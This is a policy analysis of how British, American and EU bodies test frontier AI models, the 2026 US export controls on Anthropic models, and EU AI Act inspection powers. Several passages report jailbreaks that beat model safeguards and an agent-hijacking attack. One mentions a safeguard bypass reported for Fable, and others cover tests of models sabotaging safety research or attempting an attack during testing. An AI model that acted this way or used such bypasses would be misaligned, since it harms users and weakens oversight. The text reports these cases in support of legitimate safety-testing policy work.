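Britain has no comparable hold over American AI companies. It could ban models that AISI had not tested, but British businesses and hospitals would lose access to them, and a developer might decide that the British market was not worth the trouble. The European Union is better placed to threaten a ban because its market is much larger. The United States also wanted to inspect in the audit dispute, whereas with AI it would have to let foreign inspectors in. British negotiators could at least point out that in 2022 the United States refused to let the host government choose the files or black out parts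 of them.

The 2020 law also put the penalty on companies that had not themselves refused anything. A Chinese company could have lost its American listing because Beijing would not let inspectors see its auditor's papers, so the company had a reason to want Beijing to settle. Australia's planned penalties could have a similar effect if they applied even when Washington had forbidden the test. An American developer would then have a strong reason to lobby its own government for permission, but it would also have a fair complaint, since it could obey Australian law only by breaking American law.

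## Voluntary model testing by the British and American institutes

Britain's AISI already tests American models without a treaty, relying on a memorandum between the British and American governments and on agreements with the developers. Companies that refuse face no penalty. AISI's American partner opened in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), and the Trump administration re-established it in 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

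### The memoranda of 2024

The two governments signed their memorandum on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a common approach to evaluations, do research together, explore staff exchanges and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. The memorandum therefore did not guarantee either institute access to an unreleased model.

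The institutes also planned to share information about all their work, as far as laws, regulations and contracts allowed. The exception for contracts gives developers a good deal of control over what is shared. If an American company lets AISI test a model on condition that the results stay in London, AISI presumably can't send them even to the company's own government in Washington.

In June 2024, AISI tested a near-final version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared its findings with the American institute, which had not yet announced an agreement with the company. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* infers that AISI had only shallow access, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. This inference relies on what Anthropic left out, but it is reasonable, since Anthropic described its techniques for getting answers without refusals as internal.

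The American institute announced its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024. *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, published by the institute's parent agency, NIST, describes a memorandum with each company under which the institute would receive major new models before and after their release. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements in close collaboration with AISI. But Britain was not a party to either memorandum, so it could take part only as long as the Americans wanted it to.

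### Two joint tests before release

Both institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024. The tests covered biology, cyber attacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* says the company also worked with METR, an independent evaluation group.

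The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describes what amounts to black-box access. In many of the tests, the institutes' software sent the model a task and a list of tools, such as a command line. The model wrote out its reasoning and proposed an action, which the software carried out in an isolated virtual environment. The software then added the result to the next prompt and repeated the cycle until the model finished or ran out of time.

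Staff first ran practice tasks to find and fix faults in the set-up that might have held the model back, then ran the full tests. The report gives the length of access only as "a limited period". The institutes warned that users with more time would probably get better performance out of the model and break its safeguards more thoroughly.

Each institute ran its own tests, and the two worked together on methods and interpretation. The American institute gave 40 public hacking challenges to the model, which solved 13, one fewer than the best existing model used for comparison. AISI used 47 challenges, including 32 developed privately on the British side. The new model solved 36 per cent of AISI's tasks at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, against 29 per cent for the best comparison model. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they point in opposite directions,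 so a government that saw only one institute's results could have got the wrong impression. This is a practical reason to let a second country test the same model.

In biology, the American institute found that the model scored well below human experts on most types of multiple-choice question. When it could use software tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. AISI chose not to publish its biology findings.

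The safeguard tests gave clearer results. The American institute tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and most of them worked. AISI also used private jailbreaks and could routinely get past the safeguards. Both institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release, but NIST does not mention any change the company made as a result.

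The joint test of OpenAI's o1 followed in December 2024 and covered the same subjects except safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The testers again had a limited period, of unstated length, and worked by sending prompts and reading outputs. The version they received lacked some of the protections planned for the public model. It also had trouble using tools, so the testers adapted their software, and they cautioned that a better-optimised version might score higher.

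With ten attempts at each of the 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 18 and the best comparison model solved 14. On AISI's apprentice-level tasks, o1 only matched the best comparison model, and on easier tasks it did worse.

Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the American hacking tests. An American developer may accept that from its own government but object to British intelligence officers reading similar transcripts. Since AISI shares findings with national security partners, the developer would need to settle in its contract with AISI whether those officers may read them.

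In both reports, the institutes warned against treating the results as a sign that a model was safe or ready for release. The tests covered a few subjects at one point in time, with methods that were still changing. A treaty that made a model's release depend on such a test would therefore give the result more weight than the testers did.

### Flaws that developers fixed

Tests in 2025 led to clearer changes. That September, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the agent could have taken control of the computer it was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI reporting them.

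AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of the safeguards and versions of models without the usual protections for this work. Anthropic also reported that month that the institutes' testers had found a universal jailbreak, which works on many kinds of forbidden request. It said it had restructured its safeguards in response.

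The companies chose what to disclose about these cases and had an interest in showing that cooperation works. Still, a fix within a day is hard to imagine under an MLAT. AISI has since continued to find problems. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its tests of unreleased models with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities.

Companies do not all give AISI the same access. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI company. They studied four models, including a version of Claude Opus 4.5 that Anthropic had not yet released. The researchers could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5.

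That difference matters in a test for sabotage, because a model's reasoning may reveal a plan that isn't visible in its actions. A company that shows testers less could get a cleaner report simply because they had less to examine. An agreement between states could reduce this problem by setting a minimum level of access that every company would have to provide for each kind of test.

### CAISI's agreements of May 2026

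On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their existing agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). CAISI then had agreements with five of the largest American developers.

The agreements provide for research and for testing models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The announcement doesn't list the models or the findings, so the number shows how active CAISI was but not how useful the tests were.

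The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Staff from other parts of the government may take part, and a task force of national security experts from several agencies gives regular feedback. Classified testing could make joint work with AISI harder, because British staff would need clearances that the United States accepts.

In 2024, the American institute named Britain's AISI as its partner in giving feedback to Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's 2026 announcement does not mention Britain and lists understanding "the state of international AI competition" among the purposes of the agreements. The two institutes may well have kept working together, but the American government had begun to describe testing more as a matter of national security, which gave it more reason to ask who else should see the models.

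### What voluntary means in practice

Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) calls the earlier American agreements voluntary, and NIST describes any product improvements companies make after testing as voluntary too. CAISI had no statutory basis when it announced the 2026 agreements, although some members of Congress had introduced bills to give it one.

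AISI has much less leverage over developers than CAISI. Neither has the legal power to demand a model, but CAISI belongs to the government that regulates the companies, buys their products and controls their exports. A developer that turned CAISI away would risk annoying officials who can hurt its business in other ways. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that giving AISI the power to compel companies would take legislation.

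The voluntary system requires no offence or court order, and it lets the institutes change the terms quickly. CAISI, for example, renegotiated with OpenAI and Anthropic less than two years after the first agreements.

The same flexibility makes AISI's access easy to lose. A developer can stop cooperating without giving a reason, and so can the American government. In September 2026, the government asked developers to withhold new models from AISI for what turned out to be 17 days.

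### What the institutes should share with other countries

AISI and CAISI also belong to an international network of safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Members promised to share research, results of domestic evaluations and technical tools "as appropriate". In December 2025 they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

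In their first joint exercise, in 2024, members tested Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone could download. Later exercises covered several languages and AI agents. A public model suited the first exercise, which helped institutes compare their methods. But no company had to trust ten governments with an unreleased model, so the exercise provides little evidence about whether one would.

In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) considered what the two institutes should give the rest of the network and saw three benefits in sharing. If institutes agree on methods and standards, companies face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. Openness could also persuade other countries that Britain and the United States take their responsibility seriously. And foreign institutes could contribute more research if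 they didn't have to repeat work that AISI had already done.

For information that seems useful to share, Thurnherr asks whether it may include a company's proprietary material, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or increase national security risks. If both answers are no, the institutes should share it. If either answer is yes, they should keep it from the network for now. They should decide uncertain cases individually.

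| Category | Examples | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Lessons in running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of AI incidents | Share with the network by default |
| "Gray area" | Early research, detailed test methods, risk forecasts, test results once a model is public | Decide case by case |
| "High trust" | Results before release, access to unreleased models, weights, training secrets, reports of cyber incidents at developers | Withhold from the network for now, but consider sharing with trusted allies |

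AISI's testing software, Inspect, clearly belongs in the first group, and several other national institutes already use it, including the American one. Test methods are harder to place. A description of how testers got a model to show a dangerous ability would help a foreign institute repeat the test, but also help a criminal who obtained a copy. Even results can be sensitive, because they may lead a rival to a line of research it had not considered promising.

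The proposal is sensible as a default, but it could leave other countries without an urgent warning. Suppose AISI found that a model due out in a month could disable hospital computers. Under the default, other members of the network would not see the result until after release, when their hospitals would already be at risk. AISI could instead send them a short warning before release that described the danger but not the method. Thurnherr leaves room for this when she suggests that less detailed reports of cyber incidents might be safe to share, and she wants future research to divide her categories more finely.

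She also assumes that Britain and the United States are in a similar position because both have frontier companies. But none of the leading developers is British, as the AI minister told MPs, so Britain has more in common with the other members than the paper suggests. American officials could apply the same test to AISI, conclude that unreleased models are too sensitive for any foreign institute, and exempt Britain only while they regard it as a trusted ally.

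### Why developers worry about onward sharing

A developer that trusts AISI has not necessarily agreed to trust every institute AISI works with. Each additional recipient adds computers and staff from which a secret could leak. If a secret leaked from an institute in a third country, the developer might have no contract with that institute and no practical way to get compensation.

Thurnherr expects companies to respond by giving their own institutes less. This would hurt an institute with no power to compel them, especially if it did not know what to ask for. She adds that her framework would need revision if the institutes gained that power, because they would then depend less on the companies' goodwill. That is true of access, but a company forced to hand over its secrets would have just as much reason to fear a leak.

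Requiring consent before AISI's findings are shared with third countries would address much of this worry. A testing agreement could borrow the rule on such transfers from the British CLOUD Act agreement and require the developer's consent as well. The rule would need an exception for urgent warnings, because otherwise a company could use its veto to hide a dangerous flaw from everyone except the British and American governments.

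### New agreements with Canada, Norway and the European Union

The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), published on 13 October, commits the British and Canadian institutes to regular exchanges on capabilities, risks and test methods. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The governments plan to send sensitive reporting through the channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Those channels should be more secure than an ordinary exchange between institutes, but a developer might not want its test results sent through an intelligence network.

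The agreement with Norway is looser. AISI and its counterpart, AI Norway, plan to share good testing practices and what they know about the risks of advanced models. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) specifies that it creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law.

The EU and Britain also promised closer cooperation on AI at their summit in Brussels on 20 November. Edwicker (2026), in *FAQ*, summarises the AI commitments in their joint statement as promoting safe and responsible development and launching a Digital Partnership early in 2027, but does not mention joint testing of models. Shepherd (2026), in *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders*, reports that the partnership could cover AI safety but that the two sides have yet to settle the details. He also quotes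 their commitment to safeguard their "regulatory autonomy", so any joint testing would probably have to work alongside two separate sets of rules.

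## American limits on foreign access in 2026

The American government restricted foreigners' access to new American models twice in 2026. In June it issued a binding export control, which it withdrew after 18 days. In September the press reported that it had asked developers to hold new models back from Britain's AISI, and within three weeks it had changed its mind. Both restrictions applied to AISI, even though Britain is a close ally and the institute had helped test one of the models that the June order covered.

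### The executive order of 2 June

In April Anthropic released a first version of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to selected organisations so that they could repair their own software. American officials worried that such models could reach people who would misuse them, but according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, they disagreed over whether to regulate lightly or add new safeguards. In late May the White House called off a signing ceremony for an executive order, and President Trump suggested that he disliked parts of the draft. He signed the order on 2 June. Lobbying had reportedly cut the period for government review from 90 days to 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

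The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme in which a developer gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose those partners together.

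The government's own access would come with conditions on confidentiality, cyber security, intellectual property and use. These conditions resemble the use limitations in evidence treaties, except that they protect a company from its own government. They are also weaker, because the order creates no right a company could enforce in court.

The order does not mention foreign governments or their institutes. Officials and developers could choose AISI as a trusted partner, but it would still have to wait for the American review. If the review took the full 30 days and the developer released the model publicly right after, AISI would have no time to test it before release.

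The order also states that its section on frontier models must not be read as authorising a mandatory licensing system. But this limit applies only to that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to require Anthropic to obtain a licence.

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 was released to a limited group with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI, private testers and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and that none found a universal jailbreak.

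On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring it to obtain a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Bloomberg report in News Times, 2026). The restrictions would last until further notice. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

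Anthropic turned off both models for everyone that night, Americans included. The law firm Mayer Brown reports in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the company said it could not block only foreign persons at such short notice. Estimating users' locations would not have been enough, because the letter also covered foreigners inside the United States. Many requests also reach a model through other companies' software, and Anthropic might not know who typed them.

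Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the warnings came from Amazon and other companies. Anthropic replied that the technique essentially meant asking the model to read particular code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass.

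Anthropic had an interest in calling the problem small, but Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* reports that more than 80 cyber security executives and experts signed an open letter backing its position. The Commerce Department declined Bloomberg's request for comment on the letter, which made it hard for outsiders to judge the government's side.

### AISI's access in those weeks

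The directive covered AISI, because American export rules count organisations not incorporated in the United States as foreign persons and Lutnick made no exception for allied governments. Anthropic would therefore have needed a licence to let AISI use either model.

Published accounts do not record whether AISI actually lost access, whether Anthropic applied for a licence on its behalf, or whether any British test was under way at the time. The institute was using Mythos 5 in July, when the model attempted the attack on an open-source project that AISI (2026) later investigated. Any interruption therefore lasted weeks rather than months, but 18 days is a long time in this kind of work, since outside testers of some earlier Anthropic models had only one week.

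### How an export control follows a person

American export rules cover both sending controlled technology or source code abroad and releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States. The second is called a deemed export, and the law treats it as an export to the person's home country. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick's letter covered both kinds of export, so it controlled where the models went and who could use them.

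The letter also covered transfers between foreign countries and within a single foreign country. If AISI had held a copy of a model, it would have needed American permission to pass the copy to the Australian institute or even to another British agency. An export licence can therefore work like a use limitation in a treaty, except that the exporting state alone sets the terms.

This weakens some of the usual ways a foreign evaluator can reassure a developer's state. British testers in a secure room at an American company are still foreign persons, and so are the British members of a joint team with CAISI. CAISI could run the experiments itself and send the results to London, but the results might also be controlled. The Harvard essay mentions law professor Alan Rozenshtein's theory that a single output could count as controlled technology if someone needed the information to develop a controlled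 item. Under that theory, a transcript containing working attack code might need its own licence.

Lawyers doubted that the directive was valid. It was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a particular company that it needs a licence without first publishing a general rule. Lutnick cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other applies where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's reported hacking abilities provided some factual basis for the concern about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

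The other difficulty is that someone who queries a model over the internet never receives the model. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department issued opinions that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. The department could respond that users can partly copy a model through distillation. The Harvard essay argues that this response is unconvincing because the rules on deemed exports exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

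These objections would help AISI most with black-box testing. According to the same essay, direct access to a model's weights is probably a release of technology, so an institute that wanted white-box access might need a licence even if the critics won in court. Grey-box access and white-box work through a controlled interface are intermediate cases, where the need for a licence would probably depend on what the testers could see. An institute should therefore expect to need clearer permission from the American government as its access gets deeper.

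Legion LegalTech, an American company whose developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5, challenged the directive in court on 23 June. The Commerce Department withdrew it a week later. Fiona Phillips, a British lawyer quoted by the trade publication SC Media UK, contrasted the directive with semiconductor controls, which generally set out restrictions in advance so that businesses can plan around them. Safety institutes need the same notice because they have to book staff and build a test environment.

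### The withdrawal on 30 June

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and intense talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to more than 100 organisations listed in an annex. All were American, and they included government agencies and large companies. The exemption also covered foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic.

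After this letter, a British engineer at a listed American company could use Mythos 5, but a British government tester in London could not. The Commerce Department was in effect trusting these companies to supervise their foreign staff. It could also have listed AISI while keeping the control on everyone else.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 began to return the next day. According to a Reuters report carried by the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he publicly referred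 to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. That wording implies that the company's changes had reduced the risks.

None of the reported commitments dealt with foreign testers, but Anthropic's promise to cooperate over future models gave the government a continuing say in how they were released. OpenAI was in a similar position, though it had received no directive. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers.

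### "Trusted partners" at the Evian summit

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in Evian, France, while the June directive was in force. The European Union had a particular reason to raise the directive. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the directive ended that access within days.

Chatham House reports attempts at the summit to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme that would give certain countries access to the most advanced AI, but it does not name the government that proposed the scheme or describe the terms. European leaders met Trump, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the heads of other AI companies, but RUSI notes that they did not discuss the directive and that the meeting was inconclusive. The discussion that mattered most for allied access was between the White House and Anthropic,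 which were meanwhile working together on a way to assess how serious a flaw in a model is.

The phrase "trusted partners" also had different meanings that month. In the executive order it meant whichever organisations the government and a developer might choose for early access, in Evian it meant countries, and in Lutnick's letter of 26 June it meant a list of American institutions. Britain would have had a good chance of joining a scheme for selected countries, but Chatham House warns that such a scheme would increase fears of a cyber security gap between the countries inside it and everyone else.

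### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only, and AISI did not get to test it. At first this looked like Anthropic's own decision. British officials told the Financial Times they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Publicly, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI continued to work with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier.

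On 24 September the American news site Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the United States had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before Politico's report.

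Politico also reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far and had not given AISI Mythos 5.1. Stan quotes the company's launch announcement, which said that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to reach more domestic and international partners. This makes it less likely that the decision was purely commercial, though it doesn't prove that officials had told Anthropic to leave AISI out.

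A senior American official gave Politico two reasons for the request. The United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The official also said that "they're American companies" and that reviewing models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra is hard to reconcile with a strict policy of that kind, unless American agencies had already finished their own review. But the request matches the sequence in the June executive order, with American officials first and partners afterwards.

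Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model. Trump and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, met at the United Nations on 22 September, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether they discussed the institute's access.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the government, according to a Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately commented. Reuters saw a softer American attitude to international work on AI safety. It also noted that two days earlier Trump's new AI task force had said developers must report security incidents involving their models. Butcher reported that Britain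 was preparing to call for tougher security measures and international regulation, so the restored access does not seem to have made it less outspoken.

The restriction may have lasted longer than the 17 days between the two newspaper reports. If it also explains the decision on Mythos 5.1, it affected AISI for about six weeks.

The reversal let each developer again choose whether to share new models with AISI.

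### An order and a request

The June directive was a legal order, so Anthropic could have been prosecuted for ignoring it, but the company could also apply for a licence. A customer could sue, and members of Congress could ask which statute authorised the directive, as in a letter of 18 June published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo. The government later changed its position in a signed letter.

Published accounts of the September request mention no statute, penalty or written text. Anthropic and OpenAI were apparently legally free to refuse, but they had no licence to apply for and no order to challenge. AISI took no part in the discussions. The public learned of the request from a newspaper, and another newspaper reported that it had ended.

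A request can still be effective if a company believes an order might follow. RUSI had warned after the June directive that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded". OpenAI could see that its rival Anthropic had already lost two products for more than two weeks, and Lutnick had kept the right to take the same action again. An agreement that limited only formal export controls would therefore not cover requests like the one the government used against AISI in September.

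### The American case

The government based its main argument on what these models can do. Mythos can find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them, so whoever gets it first can use it to repair systems or to attack them. If American hospitals and banks run the affected software, it is reasonable to want a short head start for American defenders. The June order paired early access with a new clearinghouse to find flaws and distribute repairs, which suggests that officials had a practical use for the head start.

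Semafor reports that American officials also objected to one of Mythos's earlier recipients, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, as too closely linked to China. South Korea is an American ally, so the example suggests that being based in an allied country is not enough to reassure them. An institute in a friendly country could also have its login details stolen or share more than it should.

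Anthropic had itself made part of the government's case by arguing that the first Mythos model was too dangerous to release widely. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cyber security researcher Peter Girnus, who remarked that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It objected that the June directive met none of these criteria.

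Kahn reports that some people saw the directive as further punishment of Anthropic. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models after a quarrel over military contracts, and the Pentagon had then declared the company a supply chain risk. A desire to punish Anthropic may have influenced the choice of such a drastic measure, but it cannot fully explain the government's actions, because the government also restricted the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and included OpenAI in the September request.

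### The allies' objections

Allied governments objected that they could lose an important tool overnight because of a decision they had no part in. The European Commission warned that the June controls "should not be discriminatory". The loss of Mythos also weakened allies' cyber defences, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The American argument about defence applies to allies too, since British hospitals run much of the same software as American ones and need the repairs just as soon.

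The security argument for limiting access is also weaker for a safety institute than for the public. AISI has few testers, whom a government could vet, and it looks for the sort of weakness that alarmed the Commerce Department in June. Chatham House argues that restricting foreign institutes does nothing to prepare the United States for an international AI crisis, and weakens the evidence and trust that countries would need to manage one. The delay also harms Americans if AISI finds a flaw that American testers missed. But AISI's own cyber tests went wrong in July, so an American official could reasonably have asked for proof of better containment before September. The official who spoke to Politico did not give this as a reason.

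Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, thought the June directive was excessive, and also inconsistent because the same administration was willing to sell advanced AI chips to China. Others doubted that the controls would work for long. Girnus pointed out that earlier attempts to restrict exports of software, such as strong encryption in the 1990s, had generally failed.

The restrictions also gave allies a reason to depend less on American companies. RUSI describes a British industrial coalition that plans to design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model", and expects other countries to turn to models with downloadable weights, many of them Chinese. The United States would have little control over who tested those models. A University of Surrey paper written in response to the June directive advises mid-sized countries to negotiate access guarantees with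 other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. In both episodes, the developers had previously been willing to work with AISI, but the US government restricted foreign access.

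## The European Union's power to inspect models made abroad

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand access to developers' models, whereas Britain's AISI has to ask for it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a company that refuses. These powers come from the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Commission's AI Office, which carries out this work, is a regulator rather than a safety institute, but it may run the same kinds of evaluation. Many of the models in its remit are American.

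### What the Commission can demand

The Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Developers have extra duties if a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The main powers are in *Article 91* (information), *Article 92* (evaluations), *Article 93* (corrective measures) and *Article 101* (fines), and the Commission's website has the current text.

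Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to provide the documents it must draw up under the Act, plus any other information the Commission needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect or incomplete answers.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself to check compliance when the developer's information is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can request access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send queries to the model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

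The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, interprets that phrase broadly. An order may cover the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using it. It may require any access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can therefore order full white-box access. The regulation doesn't specify whether the Commission would receive a copy of the weights or access them on the company's servers, so the Commission would have to specify this in each order.

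The Commission can also make a developer turn off logging of what the testers do, if the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. AISI keeps its methods secret for similar reasons. But without logs, a developer might not notice that someone had stolen a tester's login details or was using the model's answers to copy it, so the Commission would have to watch for that itself.

Before issuing such an order, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It doesn't need to name an offence, get a judge's approval or consult the government of the developer's country. Article 92 lists no grounds on which a developer may refuse.

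The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It must consider any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months, and whether they have proper security procedures. Considering contracts helps prevent bias, but it could count against some of the most experienced private evaluators, who have often worked with developers. A developer can object if it thinks an expert is unqualified or not independent.

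### Protection for the company's secrets

*Article 78* of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the authorities to protect trade secrets and source code. They may request only data they strictly need, and they must keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a system in which more sensitive information goes to a smaller audience. For example, regulators receive technical documents in confidence, while the public gets a summary of the training data.

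In proceedings that could end in a fine, the Commission can set a deadline for a company to mark confidential passages and may treat anything left unmarked as not confidential. If the Commission disagrees that a passage is confidential and plans to disclose it, the company has a week to object. The British MLAT does not give companies rights like these that they can use themselves.

Article 78 also lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU without the developer's consent, if an agreement with them guarantees adequate confidentiality. AISI might not qualify, because it has no regulatory powers, but an American developer would still want to know which countries had such agreements.

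### Fines and access to the European market

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Act also created the role of authorised representative. A developer outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative in the EU, so the AI Office can deal with someone in Europe instead of sending officials abroad.

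If a developer intentionally or negligently fails to provide information or access, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission shares its preliminary findings with the developer and gives it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The developer can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

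Under Article 93, the Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it sees a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach.

The threat resembles the one Congress made to Chinese companies listed in New York, but carrying it out would also hurt Europeans. An EU cyber security plan of July 2026, published by the Council of the EU, acknowledges that the most advanced AI capabilities for cyber security come mainly from outside the Union. A fine is therefore probably the more believable threat.

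### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out that week.

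A Commission spokesman told Borak (2026) that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Many of the questions concerned copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models and how they monitor how those models are used after release. She did not name the developers.

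The Commission also asked how much access these developers give outside evaluators and what they do with outside safety recommendations. The answers could be useful later, because a developer that has described giving AISI a version of its model without safeguards would find it hard to tell the AI Office that such access was impossible.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv explains that if a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request and fine the company if it ignores that one too. The procedure gives companies a fair chance to respond, but a developer could release its next model before the procedure ends.

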